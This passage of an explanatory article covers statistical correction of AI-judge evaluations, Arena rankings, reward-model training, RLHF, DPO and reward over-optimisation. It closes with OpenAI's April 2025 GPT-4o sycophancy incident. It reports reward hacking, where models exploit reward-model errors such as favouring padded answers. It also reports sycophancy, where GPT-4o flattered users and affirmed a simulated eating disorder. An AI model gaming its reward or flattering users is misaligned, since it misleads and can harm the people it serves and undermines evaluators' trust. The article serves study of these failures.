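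*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of labels by limiting the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. The method fits all its parameters by maximum likelihood and, by default, keeps each error rate within a 75% interval calculated from the labelled data. In the example, the sensitivity would have to lie between roughly 86% and 93%. If the true value lies outside that range, the estimate is biased, but the limits keep it from being far off when there are few labels.

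Their method had up to 9% lower mean squared error than comparable ones. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence had up to 30% lower error than the best alternative, mostly when labels were scarce. The typical size of an error therefore fell by up to about 5% and 16%, respectively. Accepting some bias in return for lower error is reasonable for someone who needs one best guess. It is riskier for someone claiming that a failure rate is below a limit, because bias can make the confidence interval miss the true rate more often than it should.

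### When the new data differ from the calibration data

PPI and PPI++ need labels from the same material as the unlabelled responses. But a developer may label one batch and then use the judge for months. Suppose the developer in the example keeps the 200 old labels and has the judge grade an improved model with a true pass rate of 80%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the judge passes 78% of the new responses.

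| Method | Average estimate when the true rate is 80% |
|---|---|
| Old human labels alone | 50% |
| PPI++ | 60% |
| PPI | 68% |
| Judge alone | 78% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 80% |

PPI subtracts the judge's old 10-point overcount, although the judge now undercounts by 2 points. PPI++ is even less accurate because it gives more weight to the old human rate. The judge's uncorrected rate is closer to the truth than either estimate. Rogan-Gladen, which had the widest interval before, is now the only method that gives the right answer.

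Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen for this reason, arguing that the share of good responses often changes between batches while the judge and its instructions stay the same. But the same judge can have different error rates on different material. If the improved model's remaining mistakes are more convincing, and the judge catches only 50% of them instead of 70%, it will pass 82% of the new responses. Rogan-Gladen then estimates that 87% are good, which is 7 points too high.

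Labelling a random sample of the new responses solves both problems. PPI++ is then valid whatever the judge's new error rates are, so a developer who can collect new labels should usually choose it. A developer who has to reuse old labels needs Rogan-Gladen and some evidence that the judge's error rates have stayed the same. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can reuse another model's labels without bias only if *λ* equals 1/*J*, which makes it identical to Rogan-Gladen.

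### Sharing one calibration set between two models

Comparing two models makes reuse especially tempting, because a company may already have labels for its current model and none for the challenger. If both models share one calibration set, the specificity cancels from the Rogan-Gladen formula and the comparison becomes

corrected lead of A over B = (judge's rate for A − judge's rate for B)/*J*.

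The corrected lead therefore always has the same sign as the raw one. If unequal errors have made the judge favour the wrong model, a shared correction can only increase that model's lead.

Fiedler found such a case with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with a known answer to every question. Two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the 717 biology questions. An AI judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

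Gemma was truly ahead of Qwen, by 76.6% to 71.8%, but the judge recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. It was also poor at spotting wrong answers from either model. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
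| Rogan-Gladen, with separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores already put the wrong model first. Dividing by Qwen's *J* made Gemma's apparent deficit 2.6 times as large, and the interval excluded the true difference. A company using this procedure would have confidently rejected the better model. The result was similar when Google's Gemma 4 31B was the judge, with Gemma 21.8 points behind after correction, so judges favouring their own model family can't explain the error.

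The judge may have been less wrong than these figures suggest. It was told to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key covers only the final letter. Some of Gemma's correct answers may have followed incomplete reasoning, in which case the judge was right to reject them. This doesn't change the statistical problem, because the developer wanted to know the share of correct answers.

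PPI++ put the right model first but overestimated its lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. With twice as many labels, the estimate was +14.2 points and the interval missed again. Fiedler treats this as a sign that no method is fully reliable with such a poor judge. An unlucky split could also explain the misses, because PPI++ relies mostly on the calibration questions when it puts little weight on the judge, and all of these estimates used the same random third.

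In mathematics, the warning signs were much weaker. Gemma led Qwen by only 0.3 points. The judge's *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference in *J* included zero. Even so, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. PPI++ estimated the gap at −0.9 points, and its interval contained the true value.

Failing to detect a difference in *J* is therefore weak evidence that sharing is safe, particularly when the models are close. Checking for a difference also requires human labels for both models, which is some of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid.

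Arena's AutoEval relies on a similar assumption when it scores a new model with a reward model trained on votes on older models. Its good results on recent releases suggest the assumption has mostly held so far.

### How many labels can a judge save?

With an unlimited supply of AI judgements, PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by

share of labels saved = (correlation between human and AI labels)² = *θ*(1 − *θ*)*J*²/[*p*(1 − *p*)].

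For the judge in the example, this is 0.375, so its 200 human labels can be worth at most 320, however many more responses it grades.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

For pass-or-fail grading by a judge that does better than chance, the proof is short. A judge that called every response correct would be exactly as accurate as the model. If the judge is no more accurate than that, at least half of the responses that it calls incorrect must really be correct. Among the responses it calls correct, the share must be higher still. Now consider how much variance remains in the human labels once the verdicts are known:

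remaining variance = sum over the two verdicts of (incorrect responses with that verdict, as a share of all responses) × (share of correct responses among those with that verdict).

The second factor is at least one half for both verdicts, so the sum is at least half of 1 − *θ*. The variance without a judge was *θ*(1 − *θ*), which is smaller than 1 − *θ*. The judge therefore removes at most half of the variance, which reduces the number of labels needed by at most half.

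The table gives the largest possible saving for judges with equal sensitivity and specificity.

| Judge's accuracy | Model is right 50% of the time | Model is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36% | 17% |
| 90% | 64% | 39% |
| 95% | 81% | 61% |

The theorem covers the first two judges when they grade the stronger model, and both save less than half of the labelling. They save more on the weaker model, even with the same error rates. So a judge that has saved a developer a lot of labelling may save much less once the developer's models are as good as the judge.

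This matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. But grading can be easier than answering. A judge with a reference answer or a program that tests the code may be far more accurate than the model it grades, in which case the limit of one half doesn't apply.

For preference votes, human disagreement sets a tighter limit. If 60% of people prefer the same response in each pair, even an ideal judge matches only 60% of individual votes. When each model has the favoured response half the time, that judge's *J* is 0.2, and using it reduces the number of votes needed by 4%. The other 96% of the variance comes from which people happened to vote, which the judge can't predict from the responses.

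Real judges also seem to save little on such data. In the Arena test by Chen and colleagues, the judges' estimated *J* ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, which corresponds to savings of about 2% to 22%. Those estimates are rough because each is based on fewer than 50 votes.

### Rankings from human and AI votes

A win rate is a share, so the same corrections apply to votes between two models. If "pass" in the example means that people prefer A to B, the judge alone would put A about 70 Arena points ahead of B, even though the two are equally good. PPI++ would estimate no gap, with a margin of ±39 points instead of the ±48 from human votes alone. Repeating this for every pair gives the estimates needed for a ranking.

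More precise rankings would be useful. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* cites Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, where the first-placed model could have held any rank from 1 to 29. Earlier work by Chatzi and colleagues used PPI++ to build rankings from human and AI votes. But PPI++ assumes that earlier votes don't affect which pairs people compare, and platforms like Arena break this assumption when they show leading models more often.

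The paper's own method, PP-Rank, adapts the Bradley-Terry fit. An ordinary fit adjusts the scores until each model's observed wins equal its expected wins. PP-Rank instead makes the following total zero for every model:

*λ* × (average of the judge's votes − expected wins, on prompts without human votes) + weighted average of [(human vote − expected wins) − *λ* × (judge's vote − expected wins)].

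The first part uses the AI votes, and the second uses human votes to remove the judge's bias. Each human vote is weighted in inverse proportion to the chance that the platform would choose that pair. With *λ* = 0, the method is a weighted Bradley-Terry ranking from the human votes. The full version allows a different *λ* for each pair, so the judge's votes can count for more on pairs it predicts well.

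The researchers tested this on ten models with 10,000 simulated human votes and 30,000 prompts that only AI judges had assessed. For each of the 45 pairs of models, they computed a 90% interval for the difference in scores. They then recorded how often the least reliable interval contained the true difference.

| How the platform chose pairs | Human votes, unweighted | Human votes, weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
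|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the five leaders | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Favouring leaders, as Arena did in 2025 | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |

PP-Rank stayed close to 90% throughout, but PPI++ failed badly when the platform concentrated votes on the leading models. Using only the judges' votes gave 0% in every case. PP-Rank was also more precise than the weighted human votes. When the platform mostly compared the leading models, PP-Rank's intervals for the scores were 19% narrower, and it recovered the exact order of the ten models in 36% of trials, compared with 29% for the weighted human votes.

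In another test, the platform chose pairs specifically to identify the best model. The weighted human votes settled which model was best in 52% of trials, compared with 74% for PP-Rank.

These gains are probably larger than a platform would get from real voters, because the "human" votes came from a reward model, which always gives the same verdict on the same two responses. Real people disagree with one another, and an AI judge can't remove the variance that comes from their disagreement. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the intervals remain valid than that an AI judge would save this many human votes.

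A platform could also use the extra precision to save money by showing expensive models less often. In a separate simulation with four models, this cut the cost by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with a mediocre one and 0.2% with a useless one, while keeping precision about the same.

The paper proves that if the chance of showing people a particular pair falls towards zero, and people's votes on that pair are partly random, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can keep improving at the usual square-root rate, however many responses a fixed AI judge reads. So a platform that wants reliable scores for every pair has to keep collecting some human votes on each one.

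## How do preference evaluations train and steer models?

Mistakes in preference votes can put a model in the wrong place in a ranking. If a developer trains a model on the same votes, those mistakes can also affect how it responds to every user. Training pushes the model toward responses that score well, including some that do so only because the scoring is wrong.

### Training a reward model

To build a reward model, a developer usually takes a language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number, *r*, for a prompt and a response. Each vote supplies a chosen response and a rejected one, and training adjusts the model to reduce

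loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)).

This is the Bradley-Terry fit again, with a neural network computing each response's score from its text.

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The size of the correction is 1 − σ, which is 0.12 when the chosen response leads by 2 and 0.88 when it trails by 2. A vote that the model got badly wrong therefore changes it about seven times as much as one it predicted well.

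If 60 of 100 people choose response A over B, the loss is lowest when A's reward is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than B's. The reward gap therefore reflects how many people preferred A, not how strongly, so a small improvement that everybody notices can earn more reward than a large one that people disagree about.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

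average reward − *β* × KL(new model, starting model).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the new model's responses, of ln(new probability/starting probability), and it is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. A large *β* keeps the new model close to the starting model.

This objective has an exact solution:

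new probability of a response = starting probability × exp(*r*/*β*)/*Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates it, because nobody can list every possible response.

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt. It gives a short answer 60% of the time, a detailed one 30% and a padded one 10%. People who read carefully would rate the detailed answer 1 and the other two 0. The reward model scores the short and detailed answers correctly but gives the padded one a 2.

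| *β* | Short | Detailed | Padded | KL | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.06 | 1.59 | 0.27 |

Weakening the penalty always raises the average reward. True quality rises at first, as the model gives the short answer less often, but then falls as the padded answer increasingly replaces the detailed one. With a *β* of 0.5, the model is worse than before training, although its reward has more than tripled. A developer who looked only at the reward would miss this over-optimisation.

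### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, fits the same votes without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution above to recover the reward from the two models' probabilities:

*r* = *β* ln(new probability/starting probability) + a constant for the prompt.

In the table's row for *β* = 1, the detailed answer's probability was multiplied by 1.26 and the short answer's by 0.46. The natural logarithm of 1.26/0.46 is 1, the gap between their rewards.

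The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the reward-model loss becomes

loss = −log σ(*β* ln[new(chosen)/start(chosen)] − *β* ln[new(rejected)/start(rejected)]).

A developer can minimise this loss directly on a fixed file of votes, which is simpler than having the model write and score new responses throughout training. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops further. The lost probability then goes to responses nobody judged.

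DPO can also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and related its judgements to how far each model had moved from its starting point. A curve first fitted to results from ordinary reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for response length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

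### Choosing without training

A developer can also use a reward model to choose among outputs. In best-of-*n* selection, the model generates *n* responses to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest reward. This leaves the model unchanged, but generating 16 responses takes about 16 times as much compute as generating one.

Developers can choose between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, in the same way. The reward model scores each checkpoint's responses to a set of prompts, and the developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest average. But this check can't detect over-optimisation if the same reward model guided the training. In the example above, the developer would pick the last row of the table. A reward model trained on different votes would be a better check, and new human votes would be better still.

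Arena's Max service uses votes, more than 5 million by Arena's count, to choose a suitable model for each prompt. A router chooses only among models, so it has fewer chances to pick an option whose score is too high by mistake than a search through 1,000 responses does. It can still send a whole category of prompts to the wrong model if the votes on that category are few or unrepresentative.

### Why a longer search finds more errors

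Best-of-*n* selection is subject to the winner's curse, just like a developer's choice among many variants of a model. Suppose the true quality of a model's responses has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error of the same size. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Half of the winner's reward will then be real on average and half will be error, whatever the number of candidates. The general formula is

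expected true quality = reward × (variance of quality)/(variance of quality + variance of error).

Each extra candidate increases both the error in the winner's reward and the winner's true quality, so a longer search would be wasteful at worst. The last column of the table adds a different kind of error, in which one response in 1,000 contains something that earns it the highest reward even though its true quality is −1.

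| Candidates | Winner's reward | Winner's true quality | True quality if 1 response in 1,000 fools the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.21 |

The bad response turns up in only 1.6% of searches with 16 candidates, but in 63% of searches with 1,000, where it wins whenever it appears. An accuracy test on ordinary pairs of responses would almost never include it, so the reward model could look excellent until somebody used it to search many candidates.

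### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Measuring over-optimisation with people would take a very large number of votes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), then at OpenAI, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They used each proxy to select responses or to train a model that produced them, and could then score any response with the gold model without collecting human votes.

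The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of KL, they fitted two curves to the gold score:

best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*); reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*).

Here *α* measures the early gain and *β* how quickly errors erode it (this is not the *β* of the penalty). Both depend on the proxy, and larger proxies had a lower *β*. For best-of-*n*, the distance follows from the number of candidates alone:

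KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). With illustrative values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, where the gold score is 1.25. Searching 60,000 candidates would reduce the score to 1.16.

The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and its predictions held when they tested it on searches of up to 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

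Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data didn't. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy's score at a given KL distance but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training earlier. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. KL distance is a poor way to compare methods, since reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-*n* did for the same improvement.

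They also calculated the possible effect of collecting new labels and training a new reward model partway through. If *k* rounds each cover an equal part of the distance, and the coefficients stay the same, the gold score increases by *βd* ln *k*. At the peak of the reinforcement-learning curve, the gain from a single round is *βd*, so four rounds would multiply it by about 2.4. This is an extrapolation from the fitted curve that they did not test. It suggests that new votes on a model's current responses are valuable, because those responses may contain errors that were rare in the original data.

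The biggest limitation is that the gold model was only a stand-in for people. The experiment measured how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also expected that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### Newer tests with more data and larger models

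Any gold reward model may share its proxies' mistakes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by having reward models choose among up to 32 responses to questions with checkable answers. On a set of programming tasks, many of the reward models over-optimised even in this short search, eventually choosing worse code as the number of candidates grew. Given one correct and one incorrect program, a baseline rule that always preferred the longer response picked the correct one only 31% of the time.

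In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, more than ten times as large as the original, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena's public data, generated 600 responses to each, and had the gold model label up to 300,000 pairs. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidate responses per prompt.

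They wanted to know how much improvement a given number of votes can support. Their theory gives the upper limit

gain ≤ *s*√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*)),

where *s* is the standard deviation of true quality, *K* is the allowed KL, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The *K* term limits the gain from moving a given distance, even with a perfect reward model. For best-of-16, *K* is 1.84 and the limit is 1.92 standard deviations. The gain with a perfect reward model would be 1.77, so the limit is fairly tight.

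The *M* term comes from counting responses. Each comparison involves two, so *M* comparisons can provide information about at most 2*M* responses. The best possible outcome is finding the best relevant response among them, and that maximum rises very slowly as the number of responses grows. If 1% of responses are relevant, the ceiling is about 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and about 4.5 with a million.

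In the experiment, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*). For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line. But ln *M* explained 99.0%, too close for the data to distinguish the two. The evidence for √(ln *M*) was stronger with the larger proxies. The choice makes little practical difference, because under both curves each further gain requires several times as many votes.

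Aouad and colleagues also added noise to the labels, so that about a third of them disagreed with the gold model's ranking. The same pattern appeared, though the fit dropped to about 95%. The range of 97% to 99% in their abstract excludes these results.

The researchers recommend letting the allowed distance grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. A smaller distance would waste some of the information in the votes, and a larger one would risk over-optimisation. A developer can use this rule to decide how the allowed distance should change as data accumulate, but not to set its actual value, because *p* is hard to measure. The rule also still needs testing in real training, because the researchers simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing responses and did not train a language model.

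### Ensembles and rubrics

One remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *k* models has an error variance of *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the winner's true quality was 1.25. Averaging five reward models would raise it to 1.61 if their errors were independent, but only to 1.40 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

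Reward models trained on the same votes are likely to share many errors. If all five overrate padding, averaging their scores doesn't correct the error. A more cautious version uses the lowest of the five scores, which protects against a bad response if at least one model gives it a low score. The title of a study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", meaning the exploitation of a reward's errors. Combining AI judges had a small effect in tests by Frick and colleagues, where an ensemble correctly predicted 68.6% of decisive Arena votes, compared with 67.7% for the best single judge.

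Rubric rewards add a score for meeting explicit requirements to the general preference score. Suppose someone asks an image model for three red cups on a table with no people. One image is beautiful and gets a preference score of 2.0, but it meets only one of the three requirements. A plainer image scores 1.5 and meets all three. Adding the share of requirements met gives 2.33 for the first image and 2.5 for the second, so training would favour the second.

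Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) propose this approach for image models and call it RubricRL. They argue that a single score learned from preferences is hard to interpret or adjust, whereas users can read a rubric and change its criteria. A developer can also see which requirement a model is failing. But a judge, usually an AI model, still has to decide whether each requirement is met, and training can exploit the judge's errors too. A rubric also doesn't protect against faults that nobody thought to list.

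### Do benchmarks identify good reward models?

The direct way to test a reward model is to train a language model with it and ask people to judge the result. Since that is expensive, developers usually rely on benchmarks, which measure how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. RewardBench, released in 2024, covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

Frick and colleagues tested whether such benchmarks predict the results of training. They took nine well-known reward models, most of them high scorers on RewardBench, and used each to train a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Llama generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the response the reward model ranked highest (the "chosen" response) with a lower-ranked one (the "rejected" response), then trained the copy on these pairs using DPO. Visitors to Arena then cast 12,190 votes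 on the trained copies and three unmodified models, without knowing which model was which.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1,216 | 1,206 to 1,226 |
| Athene 8B | 1,209 | 1,199 to 1,219 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1,204 | 1,194 to 1,212 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1,200 | 1,191 to 1,209 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1,189 | 1,181 to 1,198 |
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B) | 1,178 | 1,168 to 1,187 |
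| Skywork 8B | 1,176 | 1,166 to 1,185 |
| Skywork 27B | 1,173 | 1,163 to 1,182 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1,173 | 1,163 to 1,182 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1,172 | 1,163 to 1,180 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect. Larger reward models were not reliably better. The largest finished last, and InternLM2's 7B version did better than its 20B version. The best result was 38 points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against it.

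Among these reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a worse result. This doesn't show that RewardBench is misleading in general. The researchers chose strong reward models, whose scores vary less than those of reward models as a whole, and with only nine models, chance could make a weak positive relationship look negative. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Still, the benchmark didn't help distinguish between strong models, which is when a developer would most want it.

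The best single predictor of the training outcome was how accurately a reward model predicted individual human votes. How well it ranked 20 language models had almost no relationship with that outcome. A reward model can rank models well by recognising the general style of the better ones, but training requires it to distinguish between responses from the same model. AutoEval's high correlation with Arena's ranking is therefore little evidence that its reward model would be good for training.

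The researchers combined their findings into a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and reported that its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the results of training. With nine reward models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers compared many measures and subjects before identifying the best predictors, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did. The researchers suggest that training exploits any area where the reward model is weak, which fits the earlier example of one bad response in 1,000.

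Four of them, including Frick and Li, had also worked on Athene, whose reward models came first and second. Voters didn't know which reward model was behind each response, so this is unlikely to have affected the votes. It is still a reason to test the benchmark on other reward models and with other training methods. Reinforcement learning, for example, may require a more robust reward model than DPO because it keeps producing new responses, while DPO learns from a fixed set.

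For image models, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of four tasks, using output from 23 models and agents. Arena reports that its own image reward model, trained on more than 3 million pairs of images, beat the runner-up on this benchmark by more than 9 points in a comparison limited to reward models that score one image at a time. Because the benchmark's labels came from experts rather than Arena's visitors, the result suggests that the reward model learned something more general than those visitors' taste. It doesn't show how the reward model performs when another model is trained to maximise its scores.

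### Arena trains image models on its own votes

In October 2026, Arena reported using 5 million of its votes to train two image models whose weights anyone can download. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, the 2026 paper on the method, identifies them as FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion parameters, and Ideogram 4, with 9.3 billion. The researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained small sets of additional weights, called adapters.

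The researchers trained in two stages. The first combined a reward for predicted human preference with rewards for following the prompt and respecting its constraints. They then studied how the best model from this stage exploited the rewards, and trained a second model with new rewards designed to penalise those faults. Although the preference reward was based on millions of votes, it was not safe to optimise without further checks. The second stage could address only the faults the researchers had found.

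According to Arena, the trained FLUX.2 [dev] reached second place on the live image leaderboard, and Ideogram 4 overtook every publicly listed open-source model. Ideogram 4 needed a smaller improvement because it was already the highest-ranked open model, according to the paper. On the leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 3 June, Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX.2, had no model in the top 12. Climbing from below 11th place to second on that list would have taken at least 97 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 64%, and second place was still 104 points behind first.

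Arena supplied both the training votes and the test. Visitors were judging new images, so their votes couldn't have been in the training data, and the result isn't circular in that simplest sense. Live votes were also a much better test than AutoEval would have been, because a reward model trained on similar votes might make the same errors as the one used in training, and would then give high scores to images that exploited those errors.

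However, the test used the same kinds of prompts, the same community of voters and the same question as the training data. If Arena's visitors like saturated colours more than other people do, a model that learns to produce them will rise on Arena and might do worse elsewhere. The leaderboard result is good evidence that the training produced images Arena's visitors prefer, but weaker evidence about what a publisher or an architect would prefer. The model's rank also partly reflects access to more Arena votes than some competitors had.

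In the earlier dispute over access to Arena's data, LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues' training experiment included no human votes. Arena has now reported a large rise in human votes after training on its own data, at least for images. The rubric rewards and additional training may account for part of that rise, so the result doesn't show how much came from the votes.

Two further comparisons would separate these explanations. Training the same models with the rubric rewards but without Arena's votes would show what the votes added. A recruited panel could also compare the original and trained versions on prompts from people who use image models at work, which would show how much of the improvement remains when neither the voters nor the prompts come from Arena.

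## What happens when people prefer a worse answer?

A recruited panel can show whether people outside Arena share its visitors' taste, but it can't reveal a fault that both groups like. Someone worried about a symptom may prefer the response that calls it harmless, then change their mind after seeing a doctor. The first choice is an immediate preference, based on what the person knows while reading. A considered preference is the choice they would make after checking the facts or living with the result. The two can differ when a model is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms their interests.

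This gap is a bias, so collecting more votes doesn't close it and can make a developer more likely to choose the worse model. Suppose models A and B are equally good except in the 10% of conversations where the user states something false. In those conversations, A agrees with the user and B corrects them. If A wins 65% of the votes there and half of the rest, its overall win rate is 51.5%, a lead of about 10 Arena points. A developer who picks the winner after 1,000 votes will choose A about 83% of the time. After 10,000 votes, that rises to 99.9%.

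### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made this kind of mistake with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. It released an update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, which it credits to Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger.

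According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial when tested on its own, but believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

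Changes that look harmless one at a time can together make a flattering response score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest response earns 0.4 more total reward, and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.15. Any one change leaves the honest response 0.25 ahead, but all three put the flattering response ahead by 0.05. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and does not report retraining the model without the thumbs data in either of its accounts, so it is unknown how much that data contributed.

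Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks, including an A/B test. This kind of test gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one.

| Check | Result | What it estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | Performance on prepared tests of maths, coding, chat and personality |
| A/B test | The users who tried it seemed to like it | Immediate approval and use |
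| Expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Experienced staff's opinion of the conversations they had |

None of these estimated how often the model endorsed a false belief or a bad plan, or whether users would still approve of its advice later. OpenAI's safety evaluations didn't measure this either, because they mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed sycophancy, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy.

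The A/B test was also weak because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just been used in training. It could show that training had raised approval, but not that the responses were better.

OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the signals from users were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, which users' ratings didn't measure, so the larger number of users was not a good reason to trust their ratings over the testers' judgement.

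The testers' warning may also have been stronger than OpenAI's account suggests. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns and lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI had a reason to describe the warning as vague, and employees may remember their doubts as clearer than they were, so outsiders cannot easily reconcile the two accounts.

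By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Restoring it may not have solved the whole problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. The Decoder says the investigation found 50 mental health crises allegedly linked to ChatGPT, including three deaths. We can't tell from such cases how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, or how many involved the April version.

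### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The company said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight and let users choose between several default personalities. In its second account, the company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some volunteers try models before release and to announce even small updates.

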